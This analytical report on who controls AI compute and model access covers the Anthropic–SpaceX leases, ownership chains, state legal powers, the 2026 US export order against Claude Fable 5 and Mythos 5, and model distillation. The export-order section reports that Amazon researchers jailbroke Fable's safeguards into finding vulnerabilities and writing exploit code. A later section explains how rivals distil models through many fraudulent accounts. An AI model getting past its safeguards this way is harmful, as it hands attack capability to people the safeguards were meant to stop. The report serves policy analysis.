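Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice, according to the original terms SpaceX disclosed in a securities filing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total if the deal ran for the full three years. Musk, who heads SpaceX, soon described it as a 180-day lease. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need it back at some point".

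The companies have since made longer commitments. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their filings and finds that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, including about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December. Neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. SpaceX therefore cannot lawfully take the chips back until around early April 2027 under the first and the end of May 2027 under the second.

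Musk has also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) point out that the companies' announcement did not mention this condition, and it is unclear whether the contract does. If it does, Musk's power to take back the compute depends largely on who decides whether Anthropic's AI has harmed humanity.

These terms set out what SpaceX may do, but its staff could switch off the site tomorrow, and any dispute over damages would come afterwards. SpaceX's dependence on the rental income is probably a stronger restraint. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the monthly fee reaches $3.1 billion and SpaceX's other revenue stays the same, Anthropic's share will be about 49%. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen,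 2026) reports that the two tenants together already bring in more than half of SpaceX's income. Musk has warned that renting out compute might pay better than developing new AI.

SpaceX might also struggle to use the chips if it took them back. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that slow connections and mismatched chips had prevented SpaceX from linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX could still run finished models there or find another tenant, and it told regulators in June that the shortage of compute would make finding one easy. When reports appeared in November that Anthropic might leave after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back, though he expected the opposite (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

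Ninety days is a normal notice period for a business but a long time in a fast AI race. By the earlier formula, a tenant whose capabilities doubled every two months would be about 2.8 times as capable when it lost the chips. Such a lease could help a landlord limit a tenant's growth over a year, but to cut off a tenant faster in an emergency, SpaceX would have to break the contract or get a court or government to act.

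### Partners, lenders and chips rented twice

The legal owners of a data centre may not control what its chips compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a site Meta is building in Louisiana. Under the deal Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of a joint venture that owns Hyperion's buildings and its power and cooling equipment. Meta owns the other 20%. It leases the buildings and equipment from the venture for an initial four years, with options to extend, and will decide what runs on the chips.

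Blue Owl's protection is mainly financial, since Meta has guaranteed part of the site's value for its first 16 years. Other companies use data centres or chips as collateral for loans. A lender normally can't control how the borrower uses the chips as long as the borrower pays. After a default, the lender could sell the collateral or look for a new tenant. Many clusters might therefore change hands at once in the kind of crash that Wheeler fears.

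Several companies may stand between a chip's owner and its user. Microsoft, for example, rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. If one of those companies stops supplying Microsoft, a customer could lose its compute even though it never dealt with the owner.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI also lacks operational control over the copies of its models that Microsoft runs for Microsoft's own customers, although OpenAI shares in the revenue. If OpenAI's leaders tried to misuse their models, Microsoft could deny them access to these copies, but the same arrangement gives Microsoft an AI workforce it did not have to develop.

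Tenants' own commitments also limit them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud compute and owes much of this whether or not it uses the compute. These commitments don't guarantee that the compute will be supplied. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that have termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this spending to come due by the end of September 2027, so SpaceX could take back its chips well before much of the replacement capacity exists.

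*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. It would then rent from fewer data-centre owners, but would still depend on lenders, chip suppliers and the state.

### Legal powers at home and abroad

A state can claim authority over a data centre because it is on the state's territory or because one of the state's own companies operates it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the second kind of claim extends. It uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the investment, though this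 is probably an underestimate.

The American share could be a good deal higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, American companies had 75%. Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is on American soil. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the US government has some legal claim on

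54% + (0.48 × 46%) ≈ 76%

of the world's compute. This is only a rough figure, since it combines operating capacity with investment in projects that may never open. A legal claim is also weaker than control. It works only if the government can enforce it or the company cooperates, and the host country may give the company a conflicting order.

The main American laws provide quite different powers:

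- The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a cloud provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data are in another country. This could help investigators to inspect a customer's activities, but it does not let them take over the customer's chips.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national-defence orders first and to allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might use it to move a government order for compute ahead of commercial customers. It is much less clear whether it could force a developer to provide a model for any purpose the president chose. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.
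- Export rules let the government refuse a licence to ship advanced chips abroad, or attach conditions to one. They are strongest before the chips leave. Richardson and colleagues see American operators as a complement to export controls because they can also restrict chips that are already abroad.
- Sanctions can forbid American companies to serve a particular person or organisation. They can cut off a customer without any change in who owns the hardware.

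China also has laws that require its companies to provide data stored abroad. Other governments have begun to respond to these foreign claims. Tech Policy Press describes four levels of sovereignty in the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, with stricter requirements on European ownership and location for more sensitive work. A European government that bought a "sovereign" service from an American company might still depend on that company. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, finds that such products often rearrange foreign dependence rather than end it.

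### When providers have cut customers off

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft used its own business records for the review and did not look at the customer's data.

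The case shows that a private provider can refuse to help a powerful state with surveillance, even when the state is a paying customer. But Microsoft acted only after journalists uncovered the practice. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data elsewhere within days of the August article, so the cut-off may have caused the unit little trouble.

Amazon stopped hosting the American social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, saying Parler had broken their contract by not removing violent content. Parler went offline for about a month, and a judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service.

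Foreign governments can also lead a provider to cut off service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Neither India nor the United States, Microsoft's home country, had ordered the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

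All these customers were using ordinary cloud services, which are much easier to replace than a frontier developer's hundreds of thousands of chips. A cut-off would therefore do far more damage to a company like Anthropic, but it would also cost the provider far more, which makes a voluntary cut-off less likely.

### Territory, provider and chip maker

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers connected with Oxford University, have studied similar layers of control for whole countries. *人工智能计算主权* divides "compute sovereignty" into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The researchers examined nine public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe that together have about 70% of the world market.

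ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that nine providers had 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large connected data centres, and that 132 of these had AI chips. The AI regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had only chips for inference. The United States had 26 AI regions, China had 22 and the European Union had 27.

By this count, the EU is slightly ahead of the United States, and each has about a fifth of the total. This differs greatly from Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, because the Oxford census counts every region equally, whatever its size. The census also leaves out private clusters such as Meta's. It is better for identifying which countries have a public AI cloud than for estimating how much compute each government could use. For example, Brazil is the only country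 in South America that has one, and South Africa is the only one in Africa.

Far fewer countries pass the second test. In the census, only the United States, China and a few European countries have data centres on their own soil that a domestic company operates. The number is low partly because the census covered nine large providers and left out smaller local ones. Most countries also depend on Nvidia for chips, which makes them dependent on American export policy.

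Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the relevant level of control depends on what a government is trying to achieve. A government that fears losing access in a crisis benefits from having compute on its territory, because it can send inspectors or police to the site. Location matters less if the government fears that a foreign company will withdraw its software and staff.

### Control through chains of owners

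The owner of a data centre usually has owners of its own. Suppose an investor owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of B, which owns 51% of C. The investor can outvote everyone else at each step and so control C's chips, although its financial stake in C is only 0.51³, or about 13%. Someone who looked only at that stake would miss the investor's control.

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods that try to identify who controls a company. The ultimate-control method starts with a company and searches for a shareholder whose share of the votes exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 20%. It then searches for whoever controls that shareholder, and continues until it reaches an owner that no one else controls.

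The Net Control Index measures how few people or organisations are at the top of such chains. An analyst calculates each shareholder's share of control, including control through other companies, and ranks the shareholders from largest to smallest. The analyst then finds the smallest group that together reaches a threshold H, often 80%. If that group has G members out of N shareholders,

Net Control Index = (G / N) × 100

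A lower score on the index means greater concentration. The 2018 study that introduced the index found that less than 2% of shareholders control more than 80% of the capital of the world's listed companies. An earlier study used a different measure, Network Control Value, which traces control through each ownership link, and found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, controlled companies with nearly 80% of the revenue of the world's transnational corporations.

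Most of the 737 were large financial firms, which makes these figures less alarming than they sound. A fund manager with shares in Amazon, Google and Microsoft can vote on their directors, but it can't log in to their clusters and give orders to an AI workforce. The Net Control Index also falls if thousands of people each buy one share, because N rises and G stays the same.

Anthropic shows how hard it can be to name a single controller. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote after the stock-market listing, through a share that carries no right to profits. Business partners will mostly hold shares without votes. A trust with no financial stake will be able to elect a majority of the board. The ultimate-control method would pick the founders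 because their share of the vote exceeds any normal threshold, but the trust could replace most of the directors Anthropic's managers answer to.

### Ten clusters and five different scores

An invented example shows how much these choices can affect a concentration index. In it, the world has ten clusters of equal size. Their owners operate them, and three developers rent all ten.

| Cluster | Owner | Tenant | Host state | Owner's home state |
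|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | Orion | Northland | Northland |
| 2 | Ash | Orion | Northland | Northland |
| 3 | Beech | Orion | Northland | Northland |
| 4 | Beech | Orion | Eastland | Northland |
| 5 | Cedar | Orion | Eastland | Northland |
| 6 | Cedar | Orion | Westland | Northland |
| 7 | Elm | Vega | Westland | Northland |
| 8 | Elm | Vega | Southland | Northland |
| 9 | Fir | Vega | Southland | Southland |
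| 10 | Fir | Lyra | Southland | Southland |

Suppose also that one investor controls Ash, Beech and Cedar. The same ten clusters then have five different HHI scores, each useful for a different political question.

| Clusters assigned to | Shares (%) | HHI | Political question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2,000 | Which companies could withdraw compute from a developer? |
| Host state | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 2,600 | Which government could physically close or seize the sites? |
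| Ultimate controller | 60, 20, 20 | 4,400 | Could one person give orders to several companies that look independent? |
| Tenant | 60, 30, 10 | 4,600 | Who could direct the largest AI workforce today? |
| Owner's home state | 80, 20 | 6,800 | Which government could put pressure on operators at home and abroad? |

For a coup by a company's leaders, the tenants are the first thing to check, because Orion already has its models and staff on 60% of the world's compute. For a coup by a head of government, the two state rows matter more. Northland contains only three clusters but can give orders to the operators of eight. Westland has two clusters, but that is little reassurance to its citizens because both operators answer to Northland.

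The tenant score can also change quickly. Suppose Beech and Cedar have their own AI laboratories and can end Orion's leases on 90 days' notice. If both reclaim their clusters, Orion's share falls from 60% to 20% and the HHI by user falls from 4,600 to 2,200, although nobody has bought, sold or moved a chip. If the leases instead run for five more years, Orion's 60% is much more secure. A share of use is therefore much more informative when reported with the notice period. Starting in March 2027, that period will be 90 days for Anthropic's SpaceX compute.

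Even a long lease protects Orion only from commercial decisions by the companies that lease it compute. Northland's government could still order all three companies, Ash, Beech and Cedar, to cut Orion off. The investor behind them could also have them do this without a government order, if it were willing to pay damages. In either case, Orion would lose every cluster it has.

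## Is access to the strongest models narrowing?

Most companies and governments will never train a frontier model, so they depend on developers for access to one. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its best model too dangerous for general release and shared it only with selected organisations. In June the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models, one of which the public was already using. Both restrictions have since loosened, but most people still can't use all of those models' capabilities, and Anthropic has stronger models that it doesn't sell.

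### Grades of access

A developer can release a model more or less widely.

| Grade | Who can use the model | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Anthropic's unreleased model of November |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer invites | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Vetted users | Organisations that apply and pass a check | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| General paid service | Almost any customer, with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 |
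| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough chips | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |

Nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, but with every other grade of access, the developer or its cloud partners can still cut a user off.

A developer can offer the same model at two levels of access at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, including classifiers, small AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests about computer security. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so its users can have it find and exploit weaknesses in software. Listing Fable as "public" therefore overstates what the public can do with the underlying model.

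### Four indicators

The access lag is hard to measure because developers rarely announce when their staff start using a model. Outsiders usually see only the last part, between a restricted release and a general one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 at less than three months. But the lag varies by capability. In December, people without special approval still lacked access to Mythos's full computer-security skills, eight months after the first partners got them.

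Test scores give another estimate of how far Anthropic's customers lag behind its staff. Its internal model from September scored higher than the best model it was selling in early December, so the lag was at least two months.

It is easier to find out how many organisations have been admitted, and what kind they are. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries were partners in early June. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) lists Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. The kind of organisation matters more than the number as a political warning sign. Two hundred banks with access could protect their own systems, but they would check a developer or a government less effectively than a few rivals, courts and independent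 auditors would.

Revocability covers who can withdraw access, how quickly, and whether users get notice or compensation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that ordinary plans for a supplier's failure don't cover a withdrawal ordered by the state, because the supplier can't fix it.

Outside evaluators can have different access from customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations among those that spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its release. But such testing depends on permission. The US government's June order covered organisations based outside the United States, and its wording made no exception for the British institute.

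### Releases in 2026

The table shows how access to the main restricted models changed during the year.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | General public |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 American organisations |
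| 26 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Selected partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | General public again |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | General public |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that apply and pass a check |

The figure of 150 organisations comes from TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). They belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for using Mythos to defend computer systems. By November, those working on computer security or biomedical research could apply through two verification programmes instead of waiting for an invitation, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcement also sets a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5 cost in June.

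On these measures, access to Anthropic's strongest released models was wider in November than in April. But the government had become much more involved in deciding who gets a new model and when. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give federal agencies a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Compliance Week reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to design the arrangement.

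The 30-day access lag is short, and its stated purpose is to make releases safer, but it gives the executive branch access before everyone else outside the company, including Congress and the courts. If capabilities doubled every two months, a 30-day lead would mean access to models about 1.4 times as capable. That advantage is too small to threaten anyone at present, but it would grow if progress sped up. The NSA is also an intelligence agency as well as an adviser on security.

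OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary the process is. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and that the government approved the first partners. In its announcement, quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because a government that approves partners can also exclude them.

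OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, evidently thought it involved more than sharing names. He did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). OpenAI expected to make GPT-5.6 more widely available within weeks, and by December the public was using its newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

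### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

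The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic and the government agree that the jailbreak worked but disagree about how dangerous it was.

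Lutnick explained in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks compared the jailbroken model to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

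Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company later tested other models on the same tasks and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Fable had also been through government testing, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved its release. CEPA, a think tank, objects that within 24 hours of a company's complaint, the government disabled a model it had already cleared.

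Anthropic's technical evidence is more specific than anything the government has published. But Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, and its comparison with weaker models depends on how many hints the testers gave those models. The two sides' accounts also leave open whether Anthropic refused to fix a serious flaw. If it did, the order looks like a last resort, but Anthropic's two statements on the affair don't mention a request to fix one.

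The companies and officials involved already distrusted one another. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Some observers therefore saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

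The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure and let the company's foreign employees use the model again. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions would have access. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated over access for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

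By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

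### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The department's export rules also let officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

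The department can impose such a requirement by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreigner.

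One legal weakness is its scope, because the military-intelligence rule covers a list of countries such as China and Russia, not Britain or Canada. A more basic problem is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The United States tightened controls on exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule on weights that May, before its main obligations took effect. In any case, Fable's users never receive its weights, because they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back.

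Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it.

One of the government's two possible answers is that access amounts to a transfer of technology, because users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. Programmers can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version customers run, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States still don't cover that version.

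Rozenshtein offers the other answer, suggesting that an individual output could count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. This is more plausible than treating all use as an export, but the letter restricted the models themselves, so it also covered a Canadian lawyer using Fable to summarise a contract.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order overturned. The government lifted the controls a week later. Legal challenges are a weak protection against short restrictions, because an official can impose a restriction in an afternoon and settle with the developer before a court rules.

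### China's limits on exports

China has considered restrictions of its own. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, partly because of concerns about American models like Mythos. On 16 October the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies.

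The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order. According to Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, a company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. Developers who open-source their work would receive a licence automatically, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

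*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, which announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. So far, the draft doesn't seem to have stopped the developers that foreigners use most. But it would require them to go through a government office before each step that makes access permanent, and officials could later make an automatic licence discretionary. Foreigners could use the online services without a licence, but that access is the easiest to withdraw.

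### Safety, scarce compute or control

A developer might restrict a model's release to protect people from its dangers, to ration scarce compute, or to give someone control over who benefits from AI. The last would be politically worrying. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish between these reasons.

| Evidence | Safety | Scarce compute | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public, and the same for equally capable models | A price, a queue or a quota | Secret, or different for each developer |
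| Time limit | Until safeguards pass a test | Until more chips arrive | None |
| Appeal | Independent experts review the facts | Hardly needed | Only the official or company that decided can change its mind |
| Who gets in | Defenders and evaluators, including rivals | Whoever pays most | Favoured organisations, and few that could object |

A shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and kept Mythos 5 for a few hundred organisations. The two had the same price and the same underlying model, so answering a Mythos request probably took about as much compute as answering a Fable request. Anthropic does seem to have rationed Fable, which cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. When Fable returned in July, many subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to buy credits. Scarce compute might also explain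 part of the restriction in April, when there was no public version.

Safety explains Anthropic's own restrictions fairly well. British and American government evaluators have tested models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs programs inside many web browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, with their safeguards off, the best closed models could run code of their choice in about 20 cases. Anthropic also doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before Fable's release, then widened access as the safeguards improved. Google and Microsoft were among the partners, which would be odd if Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors, though both also sell its models through their clouds.

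The American order is harder to explain by safety alone. If weaker models could do what Amazon made Fable do, a consistent policy would have restricted them too, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to do so. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers found even Fable's original safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the government did lift the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique. Its request to OpenAI two weeks after the order also makes a vendetta against Anthropic less likely, though it fits a wish to control frontier releases in general.

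The procedure had most of the features in the last column. The government published no criteria, set no end date, and didn't explain how it chose the readmitted organisations. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick's explanation that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That standard is much vaguer than blocking a particular jailbreak, and a developer could fail it for reasons unrelated to security.

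Congress had little more information than the public. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four of its members asked Lutnick on 18 June which tests he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access. They based their description of the order on publicly available accounts and discussions with experts.

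Bad procedure doesn't prove a bad motive, since officials who feared an imminent attack might also act quickly and in secret. But the power to choose who may use the best models is dangerous even if the first officials who hold it mean well, because their successors inherit it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that access restrictions therefore need scrutiny for their effects on democratic accountability as well as on technical grounds.

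Anthropic does not object to the power itself. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a law would make access a clearer warning sign, because officials would have to break a published rule to favour an ally or punish a critic, and outsiders could see the breach.

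### Should developers have to sell what they use?

Cotra proposes requiring developers to sell the models they use internally. A second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to make it difficult for a chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. Outsiders would check that companies follow both rules.

The case for the first rule is strongest when a model gives its developer's staff a large advantage over outsiders. According to eWeek, Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up parts of protein design about tenfold, while academic and corporate researchers had to wait for a planned access programme. Such an advantage is mostly commercial in medicine, but in weapons development or persuasion it could help a company overpower others before they knew what it had.

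One objection to the rule is that it spreads dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had been required to sell the unrestricted Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals and hostile states could have used it to attack software before its makers had repaired it. Supporters could answer that the company could instead stop using the model itself until it is safe to sell. That would slow the leader down and remove the incentive to keep dangerous models for internal use. But Anthropic and its partners were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities so they could fix them, and this work would have had to stop too. Developers in countries without such a law could also carry on.

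A weaker rule would let developers sell a version with safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable. This protects the public better but leaves their staff with exclusive access to the blocked abilities, including some that matter most for a seizure of power. Another compromise would open the full model to vetted buyers, including rival developers and government bodies independent of the executive. But whoever did the vetting would gain much of the power that Cotra wants to take from the companies.

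A developer could comply with a rule on access by offering a model at a price nobody would pay, or by selling so little of it that its own staff still ran far more copies than all its customers combined. An effective rule would have to cover how much customers can use the model as well as whether they may use it, perhaps by comparing how much compute the developer and its customers use for the model. An inspector would need access to internal records that companies guard closely.

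The duty to sell could also conflict with government restrictions. On 12 June Anthropic could not lawfully have offered Mythos 5 to everyone, because the order barred it from supplying the model to foreigners without a licence. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic's American staff would then have had to stop using the model too.

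## Do open weights and distillation spread the capability back out?

Cotra's rule would widen access by law, but capability also spreads without the leading developers' permission. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good as the best model sold to the public two months earlier. If every lead ended within a few months, a company with exclusive access to the best AI would have little time to exploit it. Trailing developers catch up partly through their own research and partly, according to the leading ones, through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

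### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of prompts about the skills it hopes to copy, and saves the answers. It can discard bad answers automatically, for instance by running code the teacher wrote and keeping only the programs that work. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining answers. For every prompt, training raises the probability that the student assigns to each successive token of the teacher's answer, until the student tends to approach similar problems in the same way. The developer needs only an ordinary customer account, not the teacher's weights.

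Companies also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It solved only 47% when DeepSeek used extensive reinforcement learning instead, without those examples. The distilled model did not have to repeat the compute-intensive search for good methods that R1 had already done.

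In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three, and it identified them mainly from its own records, which outsiders can't check. The counts are also a weak measure of how much the developers' models learned from Claude. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its small R1 models, so Claude's answers probably explain little of what DeepSeek's models can do, unless DeepSeek chose its questions very well.

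Still, copying on this scale is cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 1,000 tokens of question and 20,000 tokens of answer, they would cost about $13 million at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure roughly every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. The copier also needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it, but it avoids many of the failed experiments that developing the original involved.

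Closed developers make copying harder by hiding most of their models' reasoning. Users typically see the answer and at most a summary of the steps, so a model trained on this output has to learn much of the method without examples of it. R1 was unusually useful for training other models because its full reasoning was available. Developers also look for and ban groups of accounts that send similar prompts in bulk, although the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's complaint suggest that banned accounts are easy to replace. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists watermarking and model fingerprinting among the possible defences, but these would mostly help to prove copying after it had happened.

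Some skills hardly show up in a model's outputs. An agent that works for a day has to notice and recover from its own mistakes, and a student model that has seen only successful attempts gets little practice at this. A student also can't learn skills that are missing from the teacher's outputs. When Fable 5 detected a request for an exploit, an older model answered instead, so a rival trying to copy Fable's hacking skills would have collected the older model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's previous model did so badly at writing exploits. That is plausible, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into the skill.

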